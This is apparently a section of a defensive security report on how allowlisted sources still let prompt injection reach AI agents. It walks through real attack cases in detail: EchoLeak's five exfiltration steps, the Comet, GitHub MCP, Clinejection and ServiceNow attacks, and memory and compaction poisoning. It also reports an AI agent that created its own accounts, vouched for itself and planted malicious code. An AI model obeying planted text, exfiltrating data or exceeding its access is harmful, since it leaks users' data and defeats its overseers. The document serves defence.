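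Companies with long allowlists can miss most changes if they recheck only the entries that have changed most often. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tested this approach on 19,099 entries in the official registry of tool servers over 89 days. Rechecking the 5 percent with the most past changes found only about 20 percent of the previously seen servers whose descriptions changed next, and the approach couldn't rank new servers. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) changes and also reviewing the full list periodically. This keeps a review of descriptions current, but a tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same.

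Re-approval is safer if entries expire unless someone renews them. Certificates already work this way. When a domain lapsed, its certificate typically remained valid for another 75 days of the usual 90-day term, and certificate authorities revoked only 4.3 percent early. An expiry date therefore limits the damage, but an attacker may still get nearly the full term. Shortening the term is likely to help more than relying on someone to notice the problem and cancel the entry.

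**Removing unused entries** takes little effort, and it would probably have removed the domain in ForcedLeak if Salesforce no longer used it. When deciding whether an entry is unused, the deployer has to count only requests that a legitimate task needed, because otherwise a hijacked agent could keep a domain on the allowlist by sending data to it.

**Pinned copies** are saved versions of pages that someone has reviewed. The agent reads the saved version, so an attacker who later takes over the site can't change what the agent sees. This is the only remedy in the table that protects against a break-in as it happens. A deployer can also store just a hash of each page and block the page if it no longer matches, but ordinary edits will also trigger the block. Frieß and colleagues found that content changes alone were a poor sign of a hijack because so many were legitimate.

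Each time a company refreshes its copy of an approved source, it has to decide again whether to trust the content. Carlini and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit Wikipedia's official snapshots. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but anyone can predict when the snapshots are taken, so an attacker who edits a page just before one gets false text into a copy that later corrections won't reach. They suggest taking snapshots in random order, or delaying them so that corrections can be included. A company could hold each new copy of a manual for a week and compare it with the live page before giving it to the agent. The agent would then work from slightly outdated documentation, which matters if the update is an urgent security notice.

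Pinning a copy of the vendor's manual also means the software company's agent no longer needs to contact the vendor's domain. The security team can then delete the domain's allowlist entry, so nobody who later acquires the domain can use it to send the agent instructions or receive its data. The team can't do the same for the ticket queue, because the agent has to read new tickets as they arrive.

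## Text written by strangers on approved sites

Link 3 is the condition that only trusted people write on an approved source. It can fail even when the site's operator, who runs it and holds the domain, hasn't changed and has done nothing wrong, because many operators write very little of what appears on their sites. For example, Reddit's staff operate reddit.com, but its members write nearly all the posts.

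A domain rule identifies only the site's operator, but a single page on github.com may contain GitHub's menu, a manual by a project's maintainers and a comment just posted from a new account. The page usually names the commenter, but a filter that compares hostnames doesn't check the page's content.

### Who can write where

A deployer can sort public text into four classes by who can publish it. On GitHub, an issue is a bug report or request filed on a project's page, and a pull request is a proposed change to the project's files.

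| Who can write | Examples | What an attacker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator only | A vendor's manual with no comment section; GitHub's own policy pages | A staff account or a break-in |
| Reviewed contributors | MDN Web Docs; an open-source manual that accepts pull requests | A change that a reviewer accepts |
| Any account holder | Reddit comments, GitHub issues, Stack Overflow answers, Amazon reviews | An account, and on some sites a history of purchases or posts |
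| Anyone at all | Most Wikipedia articles; public enquiry forms, such as the one in ForcedLeak | Nothing |

Requiring an account may not keep many attackers out. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an AI agent with internet access created its own email addresses and GitHub accounts. The agent then used a second account to vouch for the first.

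One domain can contain text from all four classes. The foundation that runs English Wikipedia writes the site's fundraising banners. On some articles, an experienced editor must accept edits by new or unregistered users before they go live. Other articles can be edited only from established accounts, and most can be edited by anyone. Allowlisting the domain allows all of this text, so a deployer should classify a domain by its most open part.

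### Attacks through comments and issues

In August 2025, the browser company Brave published an attack on Comet, a competing AI browser made by Perplexity. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib put instructions in a Reddit comment, as any Reddit member could, and hid them behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the browser gave the model part of the page without separating it from the user's request, and the model followed the instructions in the comment. It found the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code and read the code in their Gmail. It then posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment, so the attacker could use them to take over the account.

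Comet had the user's full access to every site they were logged in to, though it needed none of that access to summarise a page. An allowlist containing only Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail would have permitted every step.

Perplexity made a first fix within two days of Brave's report, but Brave found it incomplete. A later fix appeared to work, but after publishing the attack, Brave found that the problem still wasn't fully fixed. Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browsers always treat page content as untrusted, check each proposed action against the user's request and ask before taking sensitive steps. They also recommend separating agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, so that an agent asked to summarize a page can't access the user's email.

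Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) describes a user who connected Claude Desktop to their GitHub account through GitHub's official tool server. The user had several private projects and one public project, where anyone with an account could file an issue. When the user asked the agent to look at the public project's open issues, it found one containing planted instructions and followed them. It read the private projects and copied details from them, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad, into a public pull request. The researchers used demonstration accounts, so no real user's data was leaked.

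Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow them. GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching its server, because the server had worked as designed. Invariant Labs recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs and limiting each session to one repository. It also recommends continuous monitoring and sells tools for it.

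A year later, a similar weakness turned up in GitHub's own Agentic Workflows, which run an AI agent in response to events in a project. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) reports that researchers at Noma Security filed a public issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. The agent had read access to the organisation's other repositories, and it posted text from a private one as a public comment. *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* (Kiteworks, 2026) reports that GitHub later updated its documentation, but Noma says the design flaw remains.

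Someone appears to have used this kind of weakness in a real attack on Cline, an open-source coding tool. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an AI agent to sort incoming issues. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that the agent ran with broad privileges inside the project's automation, and that anyone with a GitHub account could steer it. An attacker could then tamper with files the automation stored for reuse, reach the separate jobs that published new versions of Cline, and steal their credentials. The weakness lasted 50 days, until 9 February 2026. Khan confirmed the injection on a copy of the project.

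On 17 February, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without users' consent. According to the AI Incident Database, this person reportedly exploited the issue-sorting agent to obtain the publishing credentials. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a company blog's estimate of about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. Cline withdrew the release and revoked the stolen token that day. It said that OpenClaw wasn't malicious and that it had found no evidence of exposed user data. The maintainers had already removed the vulnerable workflow, but one of its publishing tokens was still valid eight days later. A full fix would have replaced every credential the issue-sorting agent could have reached.

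David C's principle is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Following it would have prevented the harm in all of these cases. A stranger with a GitHub account can't publish a new version of Cline, so an agent reading that stranger's issue shouldn't be able to either.

Few deployers seem to follow the principle. In August 2026, SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reported that Novee Security had used public issues to attack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The vendors issued fixes, but Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

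### How often strangers plant instructions

The Common Crawl study that McKerchar cites comes from Google, which published it in April 2026. Common Crawl takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google's researchers first searched them for popular injection phrases. Because many matches came from articles about prompt injection, Google's Gemini model then judged whether the suspicious text belonged on the page, and people reviewed the results. They found six main kinds:

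- pranks, such as making an assistant change its tone;
- guidance from site owners about how to summarise a page;
- attempts to make assistants promote a business;
- attempts to keep agents away, including one that sent them to a page that never finished loading;
- attempts to steal data;
- commands to delete files on the user's machine.

Google counts only data theft and destruction as malicious. McKerchar reported a 32 percent rise in malicious attempts, but Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Most of the malicious examples were crude and seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site authors.

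A crawl of public pages is better at detecting untargeted attacks than targeted ones. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that refuse crawlers, which excludes most social media. It doesn't cover company ticket queues at all. An attacker may write a post for one company's agent and delete it the next day, so a monthly snapshot could easily miss it. A search for popular phrases would also miss unusual wording.

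*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), a separate study of Common Crawl, found 12,075 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses and sorted them by who wrote them. Site operators wrote 80.6 percent, people posting listings such as job adverts wrote 17.6 percent, and commenters wrote only 1.8 percent.

Counting by page can make comments look unimportant, because one operator can repeat the same text on thousands of pages. Counted by website, commenters wrote injections on 81 of the 285 affected sites, or 28 percent. An allowlist should also remove most injections written by operators, since the deployer chooses operators it trusts, leaving those written by strangers. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains, but even among popular domains, rates were higher on job and shopping sites, where strangers write much of the text.

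In a third study, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked at GitHub, where more of the attacks are targeted. They searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives, and found 2,281 items with hidden text addressed to AI agents. Two-thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, and most of the rest set rules for agents or told them how to write. Only 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items searched.

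At that rate, an agent that read 1,000 random items a day would encounter a hidden attack about once every nine years. But attackers chose their targets, and more than half of the attacks were aimed at agents that a project's maintainers used to sort issues, review code or run automated jobs. One in five named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so its author had evidently studied the project's setup. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a project that attackers have studied. The count also leaves out attacks in plain sight, like the issue title that reportedly compromised Cline.

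The projects' notes to their own agents create another risk, because anyone who can comment can write a note that looks the same. Nakibly and Babo found that ten projects had 47 of their own notes recording an approval or a skipped check. A forged note might persuade an agent that somebody had already reviewed a change.

### Chrome's guidance on trusted tools

Browser makers now warn that a trustworthy site can pass on a stranger's instructions. WebMCP is a new standard that lets a website offer tools to an agent in the user's browser, such as a product search that returns structured data. Chrome's guidance for agent developers (2026) describes two dangers. A site may hide instructions in a tool's description, or a tool on an "otherwise trustworthy" site may return what Chrome calls contaminated output, because the data includes other people's text, such as user comments. The second danger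 would also apply to a shop's tool that returns reviews.

Chrome tells developers to limit the agent to sites relevant to the task, but it doesn't treat the output of those sites as safe. It also recommends marking untrusted text for the model, scanning it for injections and asking the user to confirm actions.

Chrome provides a label, `untrustedContentHint`, for site owners to add to any tool that returns user-generated content. This is useful because the site owner knows which text came from users and the deployer usually doesn't. However, the label is optional, so a tool without it may still return text written by strangers. The label also applies to a whole tool. If one tool returns both a product's specifications and its reviews, the agent can't tell from the label which part to distrust. A site could solve this by offering the reviews through a separate tool.

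### Whether moderation removes it

Moderators on large sites, whom deployers sometimes cite as a safeguard, may miss planted instructions because they mostly look for spam, abuse and off-topic posts. Nakibly and Babo describe an issue filed in July 2026 on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. It looked like an ordinary bug report to a maintainer but contained a hidden instruction for the project's issue-sorting agent to expose an access token.

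Searching for suspicious phrases doesn't work well either. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub posts for 3,721 such phrases. After they removed text from review tools and repository owners, 123 candidates remained. Of these, 116 were false alarms, including 29 security reports or discussions that quoted an attack. A moderator who deleted every match would mostly delete posts by innocent users, including people reporting attacks.

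A planted post also only has to stay up until the agent reads it. If moderators remove a post after an hour and an agent reads the page once a day, the agent has about a 4 percent chance of seeing it, though the attacker can keep posting. Many agents on GitHub read posts much sooner. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue Could Trigger* (2026) describes an agent in Google's Agent Development Kit project that ran automatically whenever somebody opened an issue, which would have left moderators almost no time to act. Holding every post for approval would stop agents from reading posts before moderators do, but few public forums could work that way.

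There is little evidence on how quickly moderators remove injections. Khodayari and colleagues took pages that contained injections in October 2025 and looked up older copies. Of the copies they could retrieve, 93 percent already contained an injection three months earlier, and 66 percent did a year earlier. But site operators, who don't moderate themselves, had written most of these injections. The study also started from injections that were still online, so it excluded any that moderators had already removed.

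Moderators may not see some of the text that agents read. GitHub never displays HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that browsers ignore, but most agents receive them. Brave also hid instructions in an image, using text too faint for people to notice, and Willison describes how Comet read them from a screenshot. A site could scan for hidden text automatically, but nearly all the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub was harmless. It appeared in 3.4 percent of the items they examined, and deleting every such item would remove 4.9 million.

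Deployers can better protect an agent by removing hidden text from pages before it reads them. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them. With HTML comments removed, no attack succeeded. This fix is easy and probably worth applying everywhere, though it wouldn't remove instructions in an issue's title or visible text.

People sometimes catch these attacks. In the AI Security Institute's test, the agent wrongly believed that infecting a stranger's open-source project would help it complete its exercise. Sinan Can Demir, a student with no role in the test, noticed malicious code in the agent's pull request and warned the maintainer, who closed it. As he investigated, he also found an issue on another of the maintainer's projects containing a hidden injection meant for the maintainer's coding agent. SC Media reports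 that he began to doubt himself when both of the agent's accounts argued with him. A company whose agent reads issues automatically can't rely on a person noticing an injection before the agent reads it.

### Whether path rules solve it

A more precise rule might let the agent read a site's documentation but not its issues or forum. This can work well for a vendor's site if only staff write the manual and its pages have no comments, because a rule limited to the manual's path then keeps out text written by customers. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to apply such a rule.

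Several people may have written parts of the same page, even when its path is on the allowlist. The official PHP manual prints notes from users below its own text. A shop puts its product description and customer reviews at one address. Release notes often list the titles of pull requests, which outside contributors may have written. On GitHub, a rule that allows documentation in any project also allows it in one that an attacker created this morning, so the rule has to name each approved project.

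Path rules also apply only to tools that fetch pages by web address. The agent in Invariant Labs' attack read issues through a tool server, so a rule for its browser would have had no effect. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that lets a deployer name the allowed repositories and set a minimum level of trust for the content the agent sees there. The filter covers both GitHub's tool server and its command-line program.

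Some agents have to read strangers' text to do their job. An agent that sorts issues, for example, can't work if a rule hides them. The software company's agent could work without bug reports from outside projects, but it would miss warnings about faults in code the company uses. Path rules also can't protect it from strangers' text in its ticket queue.

The company could give this reading to a second agent that has no customer records and can't change code. This protects the company only if the second agent can't pass a stranger's instructions to the first. Google's Agent Development Kit project similarly used one agent to analyse new issues and a more privileged one to fix code. The fixing agent started only when an owner, member or collaborator posted a specific command. Pillar Security showed that a stranger's issue could make the analysing agent post that command, which worked because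 the agent's bot account counted as a collaborator. The Hacker News reports that Pillar's researchers ran their own code on the project's automation server and extracted the bot's access token, but reported no real attacks.

Google deleted three of the project's workflows. For similar projects, Pillar recommends separate accounts for each bot, narrower permissions and an approval signal that untrusted text can't produce. The software company could limit its reading agent to returning a ticket number and a category from a fixed list. A hostile customer might still get a ticket put in the wrong category, but couldn't pass their own text to the other agent.

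## Internal documents, shared workspaces and insiders

A lot of the text in a company's internal systems comes from people who have no account there. Those who do have accounts differ greatly in what they may see and change, and an agent can remove those differences. Even so, the software company's security team probably worries least about the wiki and the shared drive, because outsiders can't log in to them.

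### How outside text gets inside

Most companies have several routes by which outsiders' text ends up in an internal system:

| Route | Who can write the text | Where an agent later finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incoming email | Anyone who knows the address | A mailbox, among messages from colleagues |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone who can send one | The title or notes of a meeting |
| Support tickets | Customers, or anyone who can reach the form | The ticket queue, and staff replies that quote the ticket |
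| Customer records | People who fill in enquiry forms or edit their own profiles | A sales database, under field names that the company chose |
| Partners' files | The partner's staff, and whoever wrote the material they reused | The shared drive |
| Meeting transcripts | Anyone who speaks on the call, including guests | A document created by the company's own software |

The meeting transcript may be the most misleading of these, because its listed author is usually the recording tool or the employee who started the meeting, even if a guest did most of the talking.

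Zenity, a security firm, tested an email attack on a copy of a customer-service agent that McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* explains that any incoming email could start the agent. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that one email with planted instructions made the copy reply to the attacker with customer data. Zenity also attacked the coding tool Cursor through tickets in Jira, a system for tracking work. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that the manipulated tickets led Cursor to reveal access keys.

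### What access rules check

A company's documents won't all fit in a model's context. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the usual solution, retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the documents and inserts what it finds into the model's prompt. In a common version, the software splits every document into passages and computes a list of numbers that reflects each passage's meaning. It then computes a list for the user's question and places the passages with the closest numbers, perhaps ten of them, in the agent's context.

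A well-built search applies the document store's access rules, so the agent finds only passages that its user may read. These rules protect confidential documents from the wrong readers, but they don't check who wrote them. If engineers may read a folder, a supplier's PDF in that folder passes the check, just as a colleague's design note does. An email from a stranger always passes, because the employee who received it may read it.

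Ranking by similarity also helps an attacker who can guess what people will ask. A single hostile passage in a store of 100,000 makes up 0.001 percent of the text, but it can be one of the ten passages the agent reads if it closely matches the user's question. The share of hostile text in a store is therefore a poor measure of the risk. An attacker can improve the odds by sending a long email, which the software splits into many passages, or several emails that match likely questions.

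### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an employee's email and files, by sending the employee one email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack from Aim's account:

1. The attacker's email reaches the employee's mailbox. Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions lets it through, because it reads like ordinary business correspondence.
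2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search places the email in the model's context together with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the email's instructions and puts the most sensitive details from its context into the web address of an image in its answer. A filter should remove outside links, but it doesn't recognise every way of writing them.
4. The employee's app loads the image automatically, which sends a request containing the data.
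5. The app's content security policy should block the request, but one of its approved hosts is a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of other web addresses. That service passes the request on to the attacker's server.

The attacker had no account at the company and couldn't query Copilot. Everything Copilot read was in the employee's own mailbox and files, which the employee was allowed to read. The list of approved hosts also worked as written, since the request went to Microsoft.

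Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May, as Fortune (2025) reports. It then finished the fix on its own servers, and Aim disclosed the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

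Reddy and Gujral seem to go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing real data theft from a production system. The known thefts were researchers' demonstrations, and there had been earlier demonstrations. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 attack on the same product, in which an email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide the results in a link. The victim had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Willison had seen the same basic attack in a dozen products, but EchoLeak was new in needing no click.

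Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping email from outside senders separate from internal documents in the model's context. They write that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some situations, but that using these options means missing relevant information. A sales team whose agent answers questions about customers would find that loss hard to accept.

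Other vendors' assistants can have the same weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* attributes it to design flaws typical of assistants that use retrieval. Gruss, of Aim, told Fortune he feared similar problems in other agents, including Salesforce's Agentforce. Noma published ForcedLeak, its attack on Agentforce, three months later.

### Forms that feed internal databases

In April 2026, Capsule Security published two more attacks that started with a form. Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) covers them alongside the company's launch. The launch gave Capsule a commercial reason to make the attacks sound serious, but the vendors accepted that they had something to fix.

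ShareLeak affected agents built with Copilot Studio. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) explains that text typed into a SharePoint form could trigger the agent's connected actions and email customer data to the attacker. Many companies keep their internal documents in SharePoint, so a deployer could easily approve the whole system as an internal source without noticing that a public form feeds one of its lists. PipeLeak attacked Agentforce through a public enquiry form, as ForcedLeak had, but made the agent email the sales leads out.

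MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record for ShareLeak, appeared on 22 January, almost three months before Capsule explained the attack. The record's description mentions only the exposure of sensitive information, so a deployer who read it in January couldn't have learned from it that the attack came through forms.

The evidence doesn't show that ShareLeak had real victims. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reports that Microsoft lists the flaw as "Not Exploited". An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, treats both flaws as exploited in practice, but the entry is labeled "AI generated" and names no victim.

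Within months, planted text again came in through Web-to-Lead, Salesforce's enquiry form. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* describes SalesBleed, which Zenity published on 24 September 2026. The data left by a method that evaded Trusted URLs, the control that Salesforce had begun enforcing after ForcedLeak. Salesforce finished repairing that control on 18 August. The repair closed a route for data to leave, but the form still lets strangers write to the customer database, as it is designed to do.

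### Memory and records that agents write

An agent can also turn outside text into internal text by itself. Suppose the software company's agent reads a support ticket and summarizes it on the wiki. A month later, another agent finds the summary while answering an engineer's question. The page history lists the first agent as the author, though the customer supplied the content and perhaps some of the wording.

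Many agents also have a long-term memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes a cycle in which the memory system updates its store after each session and retrieves entries relevant to the new request before the next. The attacker in this model changes a tool's results in only one session. An attacker who controls a vendor's website for an afternoon could therefore affect the agent long after the vendor recovers the site, and rechecking the domain wouldn't reveal the problem.

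Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which text gets into an agent's memory:

- a document tells the agent to remember something, and it does;
- the agent has standing orders to save useful information and judges that the text qualifies;
- a session grows too long or ends, and a model summarises it for storage;
- the agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including any step that an attacker added.

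Only the first requires an explicit command in the planted text. Dash and colleagues found no robust way in current systems to track where a stored entry came from, so the agent later treats the entry as its own knowledge. Procedures can get worse with use because some agents revise them after each run and count every step that ran without an error as sound. Later steps may then come to depend on the attacker's steps.

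Researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 cases in which an email, file, web page or other input contained planted text. They first checked whether the planted instruction reached the agent's memory. If it did, they asked a related question in a new session and checked whether the saved entry affected the response.

| Agent | Instruction reached memory | Saved entry affected a later session | Both |
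| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | about 5% |
| Hermes | 67% | 65% | about 43% |

The last column comes from multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results. Hermes did worse partly because it saves to memory more freely, and partly because it loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a memory search. Both behaviors make an agent more useful on long projects, so a deployer who wants a safer memory has to give up some of that usefulness.

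Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, and other models may behave differently. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers gave the agent text labeled as untrusted, which isn't how it would arrive in a real deployment. They also left out memory shared between users. If a company has one agent for all its staff, a note saved while the agent helps one employee could affect its work for everyone else.

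Filters that look for suspicious instructions miss much of this text. Dash and colleagues tested four filters. Before any retraining, the best one caught 84 percent of attacks with an obvious marker, such as a command to remember something, but only 43 percent of those that looked like ordinary facts or records, such as a false statement about where staff should enter their passwords. Dash and colleagues recommend narrower rules about what an agent may save, and a record of each entry's origin so that later searches can rank text from untrusted sources lower or quarantine it.

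Researchers have found such weaknesses in commercial products too. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) mentions ZombieAgent, an attack that could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory through a user's connected apps. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported a flaw in Copilot that also involved poisoning its memory. Microsoft has patched the flaw.

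### Summaries that pass for the user's words

A summary can give outside text even more authority than an internal document has. When a session approaches the model's length limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary (compaction). In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and the software inserted the summary as a message from the user every time.

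Compaction, which replaces an agent's conversation history with a summary, can undermine defences that use the user's request to decide what the agent may do. Fei and colleagues tested one such defence, Progent, configured to write a new policy for each request. In their example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and the agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, so Progent treats it as the user's request and permits it.

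Leading models often flag planted instructions when they write a summary, but they rarely flag false data. In another test, the user had named the account to pay, and a planted notice stated a different one as fact. When the user asked the agent to pay the rent, policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91 percent of cases with one policy-writing model and 59 percent with another, while policies based on the user's words never allowed it.

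Fei and colleagues also prove a limit on any system that sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote which part. Let p_L be the probability that the system accepts a value, such as an account number, from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well the best possible test could tell the two kinds of text apart. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the test never fails. If TV is 0.1 and the system accepts 95 percent of legitimate invoices, it must accept at least 85 percent of forged ones. With a perfect imitation, it accepts both equally often.

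Even a better filter can't tell an honest supplier's invoice from a good forgery by wording alone, so the company needs separate evidence of who wrote it. The same is true of a wiki page or a file on the shared drive. For the user's own requests, Fei and colleagues solved the problem by authenticating each message when it arrived and sending an unchanged copy to Progent, bypassing the summary. No attacker's action succeeded in the 40 attacked sessions they reran with this fix.

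### The privilege gap

An agent may give an employee's words too much authority even when the company knows that the employee wrote the page. Someone with few permissions can write something that an agent later reads while acting for someone with many permissions.

Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni demonstrated this in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests and other internal work. As AppOmni describes it, Costello made two agents available to an administrator. One categorised IT tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He then set up an ordinary account that could file tickets but couldn't read other users' tickets, and used it to file a ticket containing planted instructions.

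When the administrator asked for help with the ticket, the first agent read the instructions and recruited the second. The two agents copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the ordinary user's ticket, where that user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to promote a user to administrator and to send records out by email.

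ServiceNow's access rules blocked the ordinary user from opening the confidential ticket directly. But by default the agents run with the rights of whoever starts the conversation, not those of whoever wrote the text they read. The copied data never left ServiceNow, so restricting outside destinations wouldn't have helped.

The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding that November and quoted Costello as calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product for these agents, recommends that a person approve each sensitive action. It also recommends putting agents in separate teams, because ServiceNow groups them by default, which lets a harmless agent call on a powerful one.

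Suppose 20 engineers at a software company may change its code and 300 employees may edit its wiki. Once an agent that can push code reads the wiki, all 300 have some chance of changing the code through the agent. An auditor who looks only at the code repository's permissions would still count 20 people, plus one agent.

Under David C's principle, the agent would have had only the ordinary user's rights, so it couldn't have opened the confidential ticket. But an administrator's agent would lose most of its powers whenever it opened a junior colleague's ticket, and opening such tickets is a large part of its job.

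### Whether accountability is enough

Insiders are generally easier to deter than strangers on the internet, because the company knows who they are, they sign in under their own names, and they can lose their jobs or face prosecution. Most employees have no wish to attack their employer, and fear of being caught probably stops many of the rest. But a malicious employee is an unusually capable attacker, because they may know which pages the agent reads and what it can do, and can watch how it responds.

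The argument works less well for other people whose text reaches internal systems:

| Who put the text there | What deters them | Whom the page history names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A malicious employee | Dismissal or prosecution | The right person |
| A contractor | The same, but less so near the end of a contract | The right person, unless contractors share an account |
| A thief with a stolen password | Very little, especially from abroad | The employee who lost the password |
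| An employee who pastes in a supplier's text | Nothing, since they mean no harm | The employee, not the author |
| An agent that saves a summary | Nothing | The agent's account |

An employee might copy a troubleshooting guide from a supplier's website to the company wiki without noticing that it contains hidden instructions. The threat of punishment wouldn't prevent this mistake, and the employee's honesty doesn't make the text safe. The fix that Fei and colleagues propose doesn't cover this case either, because it treats anything a user pastes into a message as the user's own words.

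Logs help with all of these once someone notices a problem. The company can restore the earlier version of the page and check what else the account changed. To repair the damage, it also needs to know which agents read the page and what they did afterwards, which page histories don't usually record. In Costello's test, the agents used the administrator's rights, so a log that records only actions could make the administrator look responsible for the leak.

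Attackers can also make the evidence harder to find. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction that Copilot not mention the email, so the answer gave the employee no hint of an outside sender. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack in which an email made ChatGPT's research agent send a user's Gmail data to an outside address. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so monitoring by the user's company could have missed it. OpenAI has fixed the flaw, but any company whose agent runs on a provider's servers needs the provider's logs as well as its own.

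Even complete logs only help after an attack, and an agent can send a file or change code seconds after reading a page. To stop an attack earlier, the software company could require a second employee to approve changes to the wiki pages its agent reads, as many companies do for code. An attacker would then need more than one stolen password to plant instructions, and a reviewer who sees the page's raw text might spot instructions hidden in pasted text. Reviewing the whole wiki would be too much work, so the company would have to limit the agent to a few dozen approved pages whenever the agent can push code.

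## Repositories, packages and tools that bring in outside content

Link 4 requires an approved source's writers and their suppliers to be trustworthy, and the writers' accounts to be secure. In software, even counting the suppliers is hard, because most programmers build on code that other people have published.

That code usually comes in packages, which programmers download from registries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. Anyone with an account can publish there. Most packages depend on other packages, which have dependencies of their own, so a single install command may fetch dozens of packages by people the company has never heard of.

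GitHub, which runs npm, says that publishers add over 30,000 packages a day and that hundreds of the new ones contain malicious code. It scans every version, but a person confirms each detection before GitHub acts, so a malicious package can be available for a while. A single entry for the registry on the software company's allowlist covers all of these packages. A deployer can approve much more with one setting, such as OpenAI's "common dependencies" preset for Codex, which allows 71 domains, including npm, the Python registry PyPI, GitHub and google.com.

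### Text that steers and code that runs

An approved package can do harm in two ways, which deployers often confuse. First, its README (a project's introductory document), code comments or error messages may contain planted instructions, which work only if the model follows them. Second, its code can do harm when it runs on the company's machine. This doesn't require fooling the model, which may never have read the code.

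A defence against planted text may not protect against malicious code, or the reverse. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in 2026, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode. But even an agent that never obeyed planted text would still run a malicious install script when its user asked for the package. A sandbox can limit what the script reaches, but it won't stop the agent from believing a false README.

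In March 2026, auto mode's default rules let the agent install packages that a project already listed, but not packages whose names the agent had chosen itself. Willison objected that this doesn't help if the project accepts any new version of a listed package. He pointed to LiteLLM, a Python package that attackers had compromised that same day. He also worries that documentation could lead an agent to fetch a hostile helper program before running the tests.

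### One approved install

Suppose a customer complains that invoices print badly, and the software company's agent sets out to fix the fault. The company's code uses a package called invoice-pdf. That package depends on page-layout, which depends on font-cache. (All three names are invented.)

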